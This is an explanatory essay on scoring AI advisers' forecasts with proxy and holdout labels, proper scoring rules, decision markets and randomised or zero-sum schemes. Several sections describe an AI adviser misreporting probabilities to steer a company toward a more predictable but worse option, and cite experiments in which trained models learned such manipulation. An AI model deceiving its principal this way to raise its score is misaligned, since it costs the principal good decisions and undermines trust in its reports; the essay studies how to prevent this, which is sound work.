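# Proxy and holdout labels for scoring AI outputs: how they work and how they fail

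## Scoring an AI's output when the right answer is missing

People use proxy labels and holdout labels in place of the right answer to score an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output when that answer is late, expensive or unavailable. A proxy label comes from other evidence about the same case. For example, a betting market's price can stand in for the result of an upcoming election. A holdout label is a known answer that the scorer hides from the AI and its developer and uses only for scoring.

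The principal is the person or organisation that uses the AI's output to make decisions and scores it. The AI's report is the output it submits, such as a forecast, a recommendation or a finished piece of work. The ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome that the principal cares about, and the label is the value the principal scores the report against. Sometimes the label is the ground truth itself. For example, if an AI forecasts rain for tomorrow, the principal can wait a day and score the forecast against whether it rained.

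### An adviser and two options

Suppose a company has developed two products, A and B, and can afford to launch only one. It asks an AI adviser how likely each is to succeed. The adviser answers 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so the company launches A. It will eventually learn whether A succeeded, but never whether B would have.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a company in this position, but with a group of self-interested experts instead of the adviser. An AI could now plausibly do the experts' job. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with people who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, using a public benchmark of questions about future events. An independent analysis by Dominus (2026),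 *The Copier Line*, gives less reason for optimism. Of 527 entries on that benchmark, 442 did significantly worse on prediction-market questions than the market price they started from, and none demonstrably did better. So a company can easily get probabilities from an AI, but it still has to find out how good they are.

The ground truth for that check may be missing for several reasons besides the rejected option. Often it arrives late. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of asking whether humanity will have travelled to Mars by 2030. A forecaster would have to wait until then to be paid, and trust that the payer would still exist. The paper also mentions an intelligence agency that wants to hire people for their forecasting accuracy but can't wait for enough events to resolve before hiring. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues,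 2024) includes questions with horizons from seven days to ten years.

Establishing the truth in every case can also be too expensive. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) describes a programme that asked hundreds of researchers how likely each of 3,000 published studies was to replicate, but only a small fraction of those studies will ever go through a real replication. Other questions depend on judgement or private facts, such as whether a user prefers ChatGPT or Gemini, so no outside event settles them. A principal who asks an AI for a well-argued memo has much the same problem.

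### How a score rewards an honest probability

A scoring rule turns a report and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually holds, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The idea has long been used in weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), it grew into a general method in the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

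The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In the form where higher is better, it reads

score = 1 − (report − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let p be the adviser's true belief that A will succeed and r the number it reports. With probability p the score is 1 − (r − 1)², and with probability 1 − p it is 1 − r². The expected score is therefore

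p × [1 − (r − 1)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²]
= 1 − p + 2pr − r²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The adviser controls only the last term. That term is zero when r equals p and lowers the expected score for any other report, so the adviser's best report is always its actual belief. If the adviser believes 0.7, its expected score is 0.79 if it reports 0.7 and 0.75 if it reports 0.9 to make A look better.

Squaring the distance between report and outcome is essential. If the score were 1 minus the unsquared distance, the same adviser would expect 0.58 for honestly reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1. Wang and Yu list absolute error as the loss that elicits a median, and the median of a yes-or-no event that is more likely than not is "yes".

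A strictly proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but strict properness does not determine which of two wrong forecasts scores better. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasts, 0.79 and 0.6. The Brier score favours 0.79, which is slightly closer, while the logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, favours 0.6. The best possible expected score also varies with the question. On a Brier score where higher is better, forecasting the true probability gives an expected score of 0.75 for an event with probability 0.5 and 0.91 for one with probability 0.1, so average scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

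Recommendations can be scored in the same way, but the rule is then proper without being strictly proper, which means that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but others can tie with it. Wang and Yu give the example of a traveller who values a ride at 4 in any weather, and walking at 10 under a clear sky and 2 in snow. Walking is the better choice as long as the chance of snow is below three quarters. If the traveller scores a forecast by the value of the trip it leads to, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6 get the same score because both lead to walking. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a theoretical paper on paying language models and other advisers, scores recommendations similarly, by the value that the recommended action would have under the label, whether or not the principal follows the advice.

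The algebra above assumes that the outcome arrives and that the report doesn't affect which outcome the principal sees. Both assumptions could fail for the company with two products. If the company always launches the product with the higher reported number and scores only that launch, the honest report may no longer be the best one.

Putting some other label in the outcome's place changes the result in a simple way. For any label between 0 and 1 that the report cannot influence, the expected Brier score is

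1 − (variance of the label) − (report − average of the label)²

with the variance and the average taken over what the adviser knows. The best report is now the label's average. Witkowski and colleagues prove the corresponding condition: the quadratic rule stays strictly proper with a proxy if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the event's true probability. An individual proxy value may be far off without doing harm. A steady tilt does harm, because an adviser that knows of it earns most by copying it. If the label averages 0.8 for products whose chance of success is 0.7, the adviser should say 0.8.

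### Three stand-ins

The company may already have evidence that it has not shown the adviser, such as the results of a small trial sale. It can ask the adviser to forecast those results and score the forecast immediately, without waiting for the launch. The score also does not depend on which product the company launches.

ForecastBench originally used a proxy label for the questions it took from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. While such a question was open, Karger and colleagues scored an AI by the squared distance between its forecast and the crowd's forecast of the day before. They used crowd forecasts because these tend toward the truth as the closing date approaches. Once the question closed, they replaced the provisional score with one based on the real outcome.

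Under this rule, an AI that copied the crowd would score well while the question stayed open, and a forecaster who knew better than the crowd would at first lose marks. Such forecasters may exist. Dominus reports that on 57 market questions that have since closed, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market. By August 2026, according to Dominus, the benchmark's main leaderboard used the market price differently. For closed questions, its code subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who submits exactly that price gets zero.

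An independent audit is a check of the report by a party that neither wrote it nor gains from its score. The company could pay an outside analyst to work through the adviser's case for A. Della Penna's example is a marketplace for AI agents, where a customer wants to migrate a live computer system and rival providers submit plans and predict whether those plans will work. Payment can depend on later audits, hidden tests, records of what the agent did and the customer's acceptance of the work, as long as the provider cannot change how this evidence determines its label. Audits take time from skilled people, so a principal with many reports will usually audit a sample.

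A withheld benchmark is a set of test items whose questions, answers or both the scorer keeps secret. Our company might take forty launches from past years, give the adviser only the information that existed before each one, and compare its forecasts with what happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does this for world events. Each question has a past date, and the agent may use only what was published before then. The outcome is already known, so the Brier score is available immediately. This method doesn't score the forecasts for A and B themselves, so the company has to infer how far to trust the adviser on this launch from how it does on others.

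Della Penna groups these three stand-ins in the "Proxy or holdout" row of a table of label sources. The row's examples are a principal signal, an independent audit and a withheld benchmark, and its listed advantage is that "deterministic decisions may remain possible". A deterministic decision rule, such as "launch the product with the higher number", always makes the same choice given the same reports. The company can keep that rule if its label is action-neutral, meaning that the label's distribution does not depend on the adviser's report or the resulting decision. A trial sale that ended before the adviser reported meets this condition.

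The "may" is needed because Wang and Pfeiffer, whom the table cites for this advantage, argue for it with a model in which the principal's signal is independent of the advisers' signals and equally informative. They illustrate the argument with simulations of a choice between two options. Their argument concerns a principal's own signal, so it does not by itself show that an audit or a benchmark gives an adviser the same reason to be honest about the case at hand.

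### The same case or the same yardstick

The risks in Della Penna's row are "proxy misalignment and distribution shift". Proxy misalignment is a systematic difference between what the label rewards and what the principal wants. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or check a label and the cases where the principal relies on it. The table lists both risks for the whole row, but they affect some stand-ins more than others.

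A proxy measures the same case, but not the outcome we ultimately care about. A trial sale of product A, for example, counts a few weeks of purchases, while the company cares about years of profit. An adviser that learns to predict trial sales may come to favour products that people buy once out of curiosity. This kind of misalignment is the first thing to worry about with a proxy.

A holdout uses the right measure, but on different cases. The forty past launches have real outcomes, measured in the terms the company cares about. But none of them is A or B, and the market may have changed since, so the first worry is distribution shift.

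Auditing a sample of reports is a middle option between using a proxy and using holdout labels from old launches. The audited reports come from the principal's current work, so they are closer to the case at hand than old launches are, and the auditor can apply a standard closer to the principal's real aim than an easily collected proxy. But the auditor gives an opinion of a plan rather than measuring its result, and reports outside the sample go unchecked.

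Each stand-in can suffer from both problems. Trial sales that tracked profits well in good years may stop doing so in a recession, which is a shift in a proxy. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions carry a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so a record of staying close to the market price comes largely from questions that were nearly settled and is weak evidence about an even contest like A against B. An auditor may reward a confident style and may have drawn his sample from last year's easier work.

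A holdout with perfectly true answers can still be misaligned, because the score may leave out something the principal needs. *Yesterday's Tomorrows* warns that a forecaster can get a good Brier score by distinguishing events that happen from events that don't, and still be overconfident. Overconfidence matters little to a company that only wants to know which product is the better bet, but it matters a lot if the company also uses the forecast probability to decide how large a factory to build. An adviser that says 0.95 where 0.7 is right will have picked the right product but led the company to build a factory of the wrong size.

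## Scoring only what happens, and why the decision must then be partly random

One view is that only real outcomes should count. The company launches one product, waits for the result, and scores the adviser's forecast for that product against it. The forecast for the other product goes unscored. This method has the advantage of using the ground truth as the label, so there is no proxy that could be misaligned.

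The economist Robin Hanson proposed much the same thing in 1999 for groups of forecasters. In his decision market, traders bet on the result of each option, the principal takes the option with the best forecast, and bets on the other options are void. Hanson did not analyse whether traders would bet honestly. Othman and Sandholm did in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), and found that a forecaster can profit by misleading the principal.

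### What goes wrong when the best-rated option always wins

Suppose the adviser believes A will succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1. The company always launches the product with the higher reported number and pays the adviser its Brier score on that launch. An honest forecast has a higher expected score for B than for A because B's result is easier to predict.

If the adviser reports the truth, the company launches A and the adviser expects a score of 0.75. If it instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company launches B and the adviser expects a score of 0.91. Lying raises the adviser's expected score but cuts the company's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1.

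The company would struggle to notice, because the only false number is the one for A, which never launches. Over a hundred such decisions, about ten of the launched products would succeed, as forecast, so the adviser's record would look excellent.

Not every pair of products creates this temptation. If the better product succeeds with probability a and the worse one with probability b, launching the worse one raises an adviser's expected score by

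(a − b) × (1 − a − b).

This is positive when the two probabilities add up to less than 1. An adviser whose probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6 therefore has no reason to steer the company away from A. The danger arises in choices between long shots, such as research projects that mostly fail.

Switching to another standard score doesn't help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm that uses the logarithmic rule. Under this rule, the adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. One action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. If the adviser is honest, its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only a fifth of the time, the decision-maker chooses the worse one, and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.56.

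An AI adviser might never learn this if its developer trained it only on past events, because its forecasts could not affect them. Hudson describes several ways the behaviour could still appear. A model might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score. It might also learn to maximise its score on historical data and continue doing so in a setting where it can influence the result. Selection between models could have the same effect without any planning by the AI. If a company tries ten advisers and keeps the one with the best record, it will tend to keep one whose forecasts lead to predictable launches.

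### Every option needs some chance

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, report Othman and Sandholm's general result that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper scoring rule. They work out which scores are proper for each decision rule, including rules that use chance. They also prove that a strictly proper score exists for every rule with full support, meaning a rule that gives every option a positive probability whatever the forecasts.

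Later that year, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, showed that the condition is also necessary for decision markets. Suppose a market's final forecast means B has no chance of being launched, and two traders agree about A but disagree about B. Their payments depend only on A's result, so both expect to earn the same amount from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

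With a single adviser, the principal can sometimes rule an option out and still be able to score the adviser properly, because the adviser's own report decides which options the principal might take. For example, Chen and Kash describe a principal who picks each option with probability proportional to its reported chance of success. This rule has a strictly proper score, and it excludes an option only if the adviser puts its chance at exactly zero. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove that such exceptions are always rare, in the sense that any forecast that rules an option out is arbitrarily close to one that does not. They doubt that the exceptions are useful in practice.

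### Dividing by the probability of the choice

Some randomness is necessary, but it isn't enough to stop lying from paying off. Suppose the company launches the higher-rated product 99% of the time and the other product 1% of the time, and still pays the plain Brier score. A truthful adviser expects 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.91, or about 0.752. An adviser who lies by forecasting 0.05 for A gets B launched 99% of the time. That forecast has an expected score of 0.5475 when A is launched, so the lying adviser expects 0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.5475, or about 0.906.

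The repair is to divide the score by the probability of the choice that the company actually made. Let the company launch A with probability x and B with probability y, and let S(A) and S(B) be the expected Brier scores of the two forecasts if tested. The adviser's expected payment is

x × S(A)/x + y × S(B)/y = S(A) + S(B).

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same payment as if the company launched both products and scored both forecasts. Shifting the decision can't change that payment, so the adviser does best by making each forecast as accurate as possible. The table gives its expected payment under each arrangement.

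| How the company chooses and pays | Truth (A 0.5, B 0.1) | Lie (A 0.05, B 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher-rated product, plain score | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 99% the higher-rated product, plain score | 0.752 | 0.906 |
| 99% the higher-rated product, score divided by probability | 1.66 | 1.46 |

The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues compares the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked than others, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing its mark by that chance.

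The same division works in a decision market, where each trader changes the public forecast and earns the improvement in its score. Chen and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. A trader who believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B can improve only the forecast for A, and earns nothing for doing so if the manager hires B. The trader therefore has a reason to push the forecast for B below 70% so that the manager hires A. If the manager gives each developer some chance of being hired and divides the score for the one hired by that chance, the trader expects to earn the improvement on A regardless of the forecast for B.

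A market can go wrong even when the principal randomises, if the weighting isn't right. Chen and Kash test the proportional rule described above in a market that puts the two options at 0.8 and 0.7. A trader who thinks both numbers are correct does best by moving them both to 0.75, and the principal then can't tell from the market which option is better.

AI systems can also learn from such scores, at least in simulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained several agents with strictly proper decision scores. In a contextual bandit problem, a system chooses repeatedly between options as circumstances change and sees only the chosen option's result, as the company does over many launches.

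The argument assumes that the adviser cares only about its expected score. An adviser with its own stake in whether B launches could still gain by lying.

### What the randomness costs

With a 1% chance of launching B, the company gives up 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.004 successes per decision, or one in every 250 decisions. Many companies would accept that loss to get honest forecasts of both products. But the loss depends on the gap between the options. If the rejected option could bankrupt the company, even a 1% chance of launching it might be too high.

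A bigger difficulty is that the payments vary widely. The honest adviser receives 0.758 when A is launched, whether or not it succeeds. When B is launched, the score is multiplied by 100, so the adviser receives 99 if B fails, as expected, and 19 if it succeeds. More than half of the adviser's expected payment of 1.66 comes from launches of B, which happen once in a hundred decisions. The standard deviation of a single payment is about 9.3.

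This makes the payments a poor measure of the adviser's quality in the short run. The lie in the table lowers the average payment by 0.2, and it would take about 8,400 decisions for that gap to reach two standard errors. The company can reduce the spread by subtracting 1 from every score before the division, so that a perfect forecast earns zero and any error loses points. The standard deviation then falls to about 2.6, and the number of decisions needed falls to a little over 600. But the adviser then owes 81 points if the company launches B and it succeeds, and a human expert would be unlikely to sign such a contract. Hudson makes a related objection for machine learning, which is that the training data needed grows without limit as the probabilities approach zero.

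The principal must also be able to afford the largest possible payment. Chen and colleagues show that if a decision rule lets an option's probability come arbitrarily close to zero, the worst-case loss in a strictly proper decision market has no upper limit. Because each payment is divided by the probability of the option taken, the budget sets a minimum probability for every option, equal to the largest undivided payment divided by the budget. For a single adviser on a Brier score between 0 and 1, a budget of 100 points allows a probability as low as 1%, while a budget of 20 points requires at least 5%. With ten options and a 5% minimum, the nine inferior options would take up 45% of the probability, so the company could take the best one only 55% of the time.

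Some researchers have tried to change who bears this risk in decision markets. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that transfers it from the market's creator to a third party who is indifferent to risk. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) replaces direct scoring with securities trading, which has the same expected payoff but may distribute the actual payoffs differently. Both arrangements still require taking the worse option occasionally.

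The hardest part may be keeping the promise to follow the draw. If the draw picks B after the forecasts have shown that B is probably a bad product, the company has a strong reason to draw again. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who risks hiring a slower developer just to keep the forecasters honest is "simply not credible". They think decision markets will probably need a more credible design before anyone uses them in practice.

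Even a little cheating brings the problem back. Suppose the company announces a 1% chance of launching the lower-rated product but quietly ignores half of those draws, while still dividing scores by 0.99 and 0.01. The adviser then scores about 1.21 by reporting the truth, but about 1.23 by reporting 0.23 for A and 0.24 for B, which gets B launched nearly every time. Even an honest company could make this mistake because, as Hudson points out, decision makers may not know the exact probabilities with which they act.

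According to the 2014 paper, the company doesn't have to fix its decision rule in advance. It can read the forecasts first and then choose any probabilities that give every option a chance, as long as the adviser believes that it will do so and will divide the score correctly. If the company can't convince the adviser of this, it could score against evidence it already holds. It could also keep scoring against real outcomes but change what it asks for or how many advisers it asks.

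### Asking only for a recommendation

The company may not need an honest forecast for both products. It could ask the adviser which one to launch, follow the advice every time, and pay it a share of the result. An adviser that earns one point for each success expects 0.5 points from recommending A and 0.1 from recommending B, so it recommends A.

The company can get an honest forecast for the launched product as well, by paying the Brier score plus one point for a success. If the adviser believes p and reports r, its expected payment is

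1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + p = 1 + p² − (r − p)².

The best report is still r = p, and a product with a higher chance of success now earns a higher score on average, 1.25 for A and 1.01 for B. The bonus must be at least one point to work for every pair of products. With a half-point bonus, an adviser would prefer a product with a 0.1 chance of success to one with a 0.3 chance. Apart from a constant, the score with the one-point bonus is the one Othman and Sandholm constructed for a principal who always takes the option with the highest chance of success. Chen and Kash call such a score quasi-strictly proper, because it gives the adviser a strict reason to be honest about the option taken but not about the others.

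This is consistent with the results on full support, because the principal no longer requires strict honesty about the rejected option. The principal learns that A is the better product but gets no reliable estimate of how good B was.

The 2014 paper shows when a recommendation scheme can exist for a single adviser who maximises its expected payment. The principal's preferences over the possible results must have what the paper calls a convex weak utility representation. Roughly, this means that the principal never prefers a random mixture of two options to the better of the two. Anyone who maximises expected value meets this condition.

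Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that when the principal always follows the advice, it can strictly reward the adviser for honestly reporting only one thing about the result, the expected utility of the recommended action. Rewarding accuracy about other features too, such as how widely profits might vary, would give the adviser a reason to recommend a worse action. Suppose the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action leads to one outcome for certain. A quadratic score for predicting the outcome gives an honest adviser 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad one.

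Oesterheld and Conitzer show that all proper schemes of this kind amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. For example, suppose a full share pays 1 if the launched product succeeds, and the price rises from 0 to 1 as the adviser buys more of it. An adviser that believes the product has a 0.5 chance of success will buy half a share, which reveals its belief. It pays 0.125 for something it values at 0.25, so it expects a profit of 0.125. Had it recommended B, it would have bought a tenth of a share and expected a profit of only 0.005.

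With several advisers, the scheme generally cannot let any of them profit from the project's failure, so they are not allowed to bet against it. Unlike a prediction market, it also can't pay them according to how much they changed the principal's mind. An adviser whose information turns out to be useless can still expect a reward.

Hudson mainly objects that the principal has to specify its utility function, which is often difficult. The company can count profits, but it may also care about its reputation or its customers' safety, and an adviser paid only from profits has no reason to consider these. Hudson adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or its ability to report the result honestly. A plain accuracy score avoids these problems because the principal never has to say which outcomes are good.

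### Setting two advisers against each other

Hudson's own proposal keeps the plain accuracy score and a deterministic choice, but uses at least two advisers. With two, each forecasts both products, and each receives a net score: its accuracy score on the launched product minus the other adviser's. The net scores always add up to zero. Launching a more predictable product raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither adviser gains from it.

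In one version, the company takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each product and launches the product that looks best. Suppose both advisers give the false forecasts from before, 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The company launches B and both earn zero. Either adviser can do better by honestly reporting 0.5 for A, because the company would then launch A. The honest adviser would expect a score of 0.75 against its rival's 0.5475, a gain of about 0.2. An adviser also does worse by exaggerating. If one reports 0.6 for B and its rival is honest, the company launches B and the exaggerator expects to lose 0.25.

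In an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the company takes its best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Averaging the forecasts also works for two advisers if the company's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition called independence. With three or more, one adviser may be unable to outweigh the others' false forecasts, so averaging works only if the advisers cooperate or the choice of whose forecasts count is slightly random. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score, one that treats all outcomes, actions and advisers alike, can achieve this result.

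The proofs assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption, because a company usually consults several advisers hoping they know different things. If one adviser knows much more than its rival about B but no more about A, it can expect to win only if the company launches B. As in the market for the two developers, it then has a reason to steer the company toward B.

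Two copies of one AI are more likely to have equal knowledge, but if they always give identical reports, both score zero whatever they say. Each copy has an incentive to be honest only if it can change its answer while the other's stays fixed. Hudson's training method allows this by treating one copy's prediction as fixed while it updates the other copy.

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where models could learn to influence the principal's choice. Models trained on an ordinary accuracy score learned to do this. They became very accurate about the actions the principal took but less accurate about actions in general, and the principal's utility levelled off early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and the principal's utility kept rising.

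Hudson's second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training in which predictions could no longer affect the decision. Because the two predictions differed, the result is also some evidence that the method still works when advisers disagree modestly.

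## Scoring against the principal's own signal

A principal that already has some evidence about the options can score an adviser without randomising or hiring a rival adviser. *Decision Markets Implementations* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who must choose between two treatments and consults a specialist on each. Giving the patient the treatment with the worse forecast, just to keep the specialists honest, appears unethical. But the doctor knows the patient, so has some private information about which treatment is likely to work.

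Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring advisers against information of this kind, which they call the principal's signal. In our example, the signal could be the result of the trial sale, which the company has kept to itself. The company asks the adviser how likely it is that a trial of each product would go well. It scores the forecast for the product it tried, then launches whichever product looks best given the forecasts and the trial result.

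In the original scheme, several advisers report in turn. As in a decision market, each adviser's reward is the amount by which its report improves the forecasts' score, but here the forecasts are scored against the principal's own signal.

### Why the choice no longer affects the score

Suppose the company scores only the product it launches, and let x be the chance that it launches A. The adviser expects

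x × S(A) + (1 − x) × S(B),

where S(A) and S(B) are the expected Brier scores of the two forecasts. The forecast for A affects this sum twice, because it determines S(A) and also helps determine x. That is why the adviser could gain by reporting 0.05 for A instead of 0.5: the company then launched B and never scored the bad forecast for A.

If the company scores the forecasts against its trial, the adviser expects

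w × T(A) + (1 − w) × T(B),

where T(A) and T(B) are the expected scores against a trial result and w is the chance, as the adviser sees it, that the company tried A. The company picked the product to try before it asked for advice, so no report can change w. A false forecast for A now lowers T(A) and does nothing else. The adviser does best by forecasting each trial honestly.

This argument holds only if w is strictly between 0 and 1. If the adviser knows that the company tried only A, it can say anything about B, because its forecast for B will never count. Wang and Pfeiffer's principal has a signal about only one option, so a company in that position should keep secret which product it tried. The adviser then doesn't know which forecast will count, as under a random decision rule, but the company doesn't have to launch a bad product to create that uncertainty.

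The trial result is action-neutral, meaning that, given what the advisers know, no report can change the label's distribution. Della Penna states this condition as a formal assumption. The outcome of a decision the principal made before reading the report also satisfies it. A complete list of the outcomes under every option would too, but no one can observe such a list.

Della Penna uses this assumption to show that honest reporting is an equilibrium when the principal pays by a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest report contains the adviser's true probabilities for the label, and the adviser has no other interest in the decision. Under these conditions, any lie that changes the forecast lowers the adviser's average payment.

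Preventing the adviser from tampering with the label is not enough to make the label action-neutral. For example, the adviser cannot alter the company's audited profits from a launch, but it can influence which product's profits the company will see. That influence was enough for the adviser to benefit from lying about A.

### From a forecast of the signal to a choice

The adviser is now forecasting trials, while the company wants to know about launches. To get from one to the other, the company needs to know how reliable the trial is. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal is right two times in three: an option that would succeed gives a good signal with probability 2/3, and an option that would fail does so with probability 1/3. If the adviser believes that a product will succeed with probability q, its honest forecast of a good trial is

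q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = 1/3 + q/3.

An adviser that gives A a 0.7 chance of success and B a 0.6 chance should therefore forecast 0.567 and 0.533. The company recovers the original beliefs by multiplying each forecast by three and subtracting one.

The company can use the trial result both to score the adviser and to improve its own decision. Suppose it tried A and the trial went badly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, A's chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.54. This is below B's 0.6, so the company launches B. If the trial had gone well, A's chance would have risen to 0.82.

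Wang and Pfeiffer give an example with two advisers and two options that each start with a one-half chance of success. One adviser gets a good signal about option 1 and the other gets one about option 2, which raises each option's chance to two-thirds. The principal has a bad signal about option 1 that lowers its chance back to one half, so she chooses option 2. The adviser who raised the forecast for option 1 loses points this time, although it could expect a small gain on average.

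The paper's table for this example gives the advisers' reports as 0.67, the chance of success, but the best forecast of the principal's signal is 5/9, or about 0.56. An adviser who reported 0.67 would score worse on average against this signal than one who left the forecast at 0.5.

A noisy signal also weakens the incentive to be honest. If the adviser pretends to believe a different probability, its forecast of the trial moves by only a third of the difference. The Brier score squares that error, so the expected penalty for lying is one ninth of what it would be against the true outcome. If the adviser believes A's chance is 0.5 but reports as if it were 0.05, the expected penalty is 0.2025 when the company scores it against A's real result and 0.0225 when the company scores it against the trial.

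More generally, if a signal is right with probability c, a share (2c − 1)² of the penalty remains. That share is 64% when the signal is right 90% of the time and 1% when it is right 55% of the time.

The company can restore the original penalty by multiplying its payments by nine, but this also multiplies the part of the payment that depends on luck. The company would need about 180 trials like this one, or about 20 real outcomes, for the average scores of the false report about A and the honest one to differ by two standard errors.

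The conversion also magnifies errors from careless reporting. If an adviser rounds 0.567 to 0.6, the company will think that A has a 0.8 chance of success.

### Simulated advisers

Wang and Pfeiffer tested the scheme with three computer agents and a principal who also learned from experience. In each round the principal had to choose between two options. She and each agent received a signal about one of the options, and each signal was right two times in three. The agents forecast the principal's signal in turn, and she scored them with the Brier rule. She then chose an option, saw whether it succeeded, and adjusted how she combined her signal with the final forecasts.

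The forecasts settled after about 5 million rounds. By then the principal chose successful options as often as a Bayesian model with access to every signal. So the agents had learned to pass on what they knew, although the scoring rewarded them only for predicting the principal's signal.

In related simulations by Wang, a single agent scored only on the chosen option did learn to misreport, as the theory predicts. This makes the result more convincing, because it shows that these learners can manage at least simple manipulation. But the agents compute their reports as weighted sums of their inputs, and Wang notes that such agents may fail to learn complex strategies, some of which a language model might find.

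While she was learning, the simulated principal also chose at random, with better odds for the option she preferred, so that she could learn from both. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that a principal who already knows how signals relate to outcomes can choose deterministically without changing the agents' incentives. A company that makes a few launches a year will not have 5 million attempts from which to learn that relationship, so it would have to learn it another way.

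### Scoring a forecast of success directly

The company might prefer to ask for the chance of success and score the answer against the trial result. With a plain Brier score, an adviser that believes the chance is 0.7 would report 0.567 instead of 0.7, because 0.567 is the average trial result for a product with that chance of success.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that the quadratic score is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased. The trial is biased even though it errs equally often on good and bad products, because its mistakes pull every average toward one half.

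Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct the score when the principal knows how often the label is wrong. Let e1 be the chance that the trial goes badly for a product that would succeed, and e0 the chance that it goes well for one that would fail. Let S1 be the score that the adviser's report would earn if the product succeeded, and S0 the score it would earn if the product failed. The company pays

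[(1 − e0) × S1 − e1 × S0] / (1 − e0 − e1) after a good trial, and

[(1 − e1) × S0 − e0 × S1] / (1 − e0 − e1) after a bad one.

For our trial both error rates are one third, so these payments simplify to 2 × S1 − S0 and 2 × S0 − S1. An adviser that reports 0.7 gets 1.31 after a good trial and 0.11 after a bad one. If the product would succeed, a good trial is twice as likely as a bad one, so the average payment is 0.91, which is what the Brier score would have paid for a real success. If the product would fail, the average is 0.51, which matches the Brier score for a real failure. So the adviser should report its true belief about success.

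The correction restores the full penalty for lying but makes scores more variable. The corrected scores after a good and a bad trial differ by 1.2, whereas the scores for a real success and a real failure would differ by 0.4. The gap between the corrected scores grows without limit as the signal approaches a coin flip, where the formula divides by zero.

This method and the forecast of the trial depend on the same error rates. Suppose the company thinks its trial is right 80% of the time, but the trial is right only two-thirds of the time. If the company converts a forecast of the trial, it will infer that an adviser who believes 0.7 believes 0.61. If it uses the corrected score instead, an adviser with the same belief will do best by reporting 0.61.

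Liu and Chen also describe a way to estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. It uses reports from many people on many questions, with three people answering each one. Suppose 60% of products would succeed and each person is right two times in three, independently of the others. Each then predicts success 53% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would both predict success for 28% of products, but two of these people would do so for 31%, and the excess shows how accurate they are.

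The method uses how often one person says yes, how often two people both say yes, and how often three all do. The principal can calculate both error rates from these frequencies if they also know whether successes or failures are more common overall. They need to know this because a group that always gave the opposite of its true answers would produce the same pattern of agreement. Liu and Chen found that, on seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked reports in much the same order as scores based on the true answers.

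*Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scoring for forecasts about scientific claims, estimating both the stand-in answers and their error rates from the participants' predictions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) compares surrogate scoring with the approach of Witkowski and colleagues, who look for a nearly unbiased proxy instead of correcting for a proxy's errors.

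### A test on geopolitical forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested their approach on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied the United States intelligence community with probabilities for world events. A typical question was whether Angela Merkel would win the next election for Chancellor of Germany. They used forecasts from the first week of each question, which left 426 forecasters, 5,728 forecasts and 98 questions.

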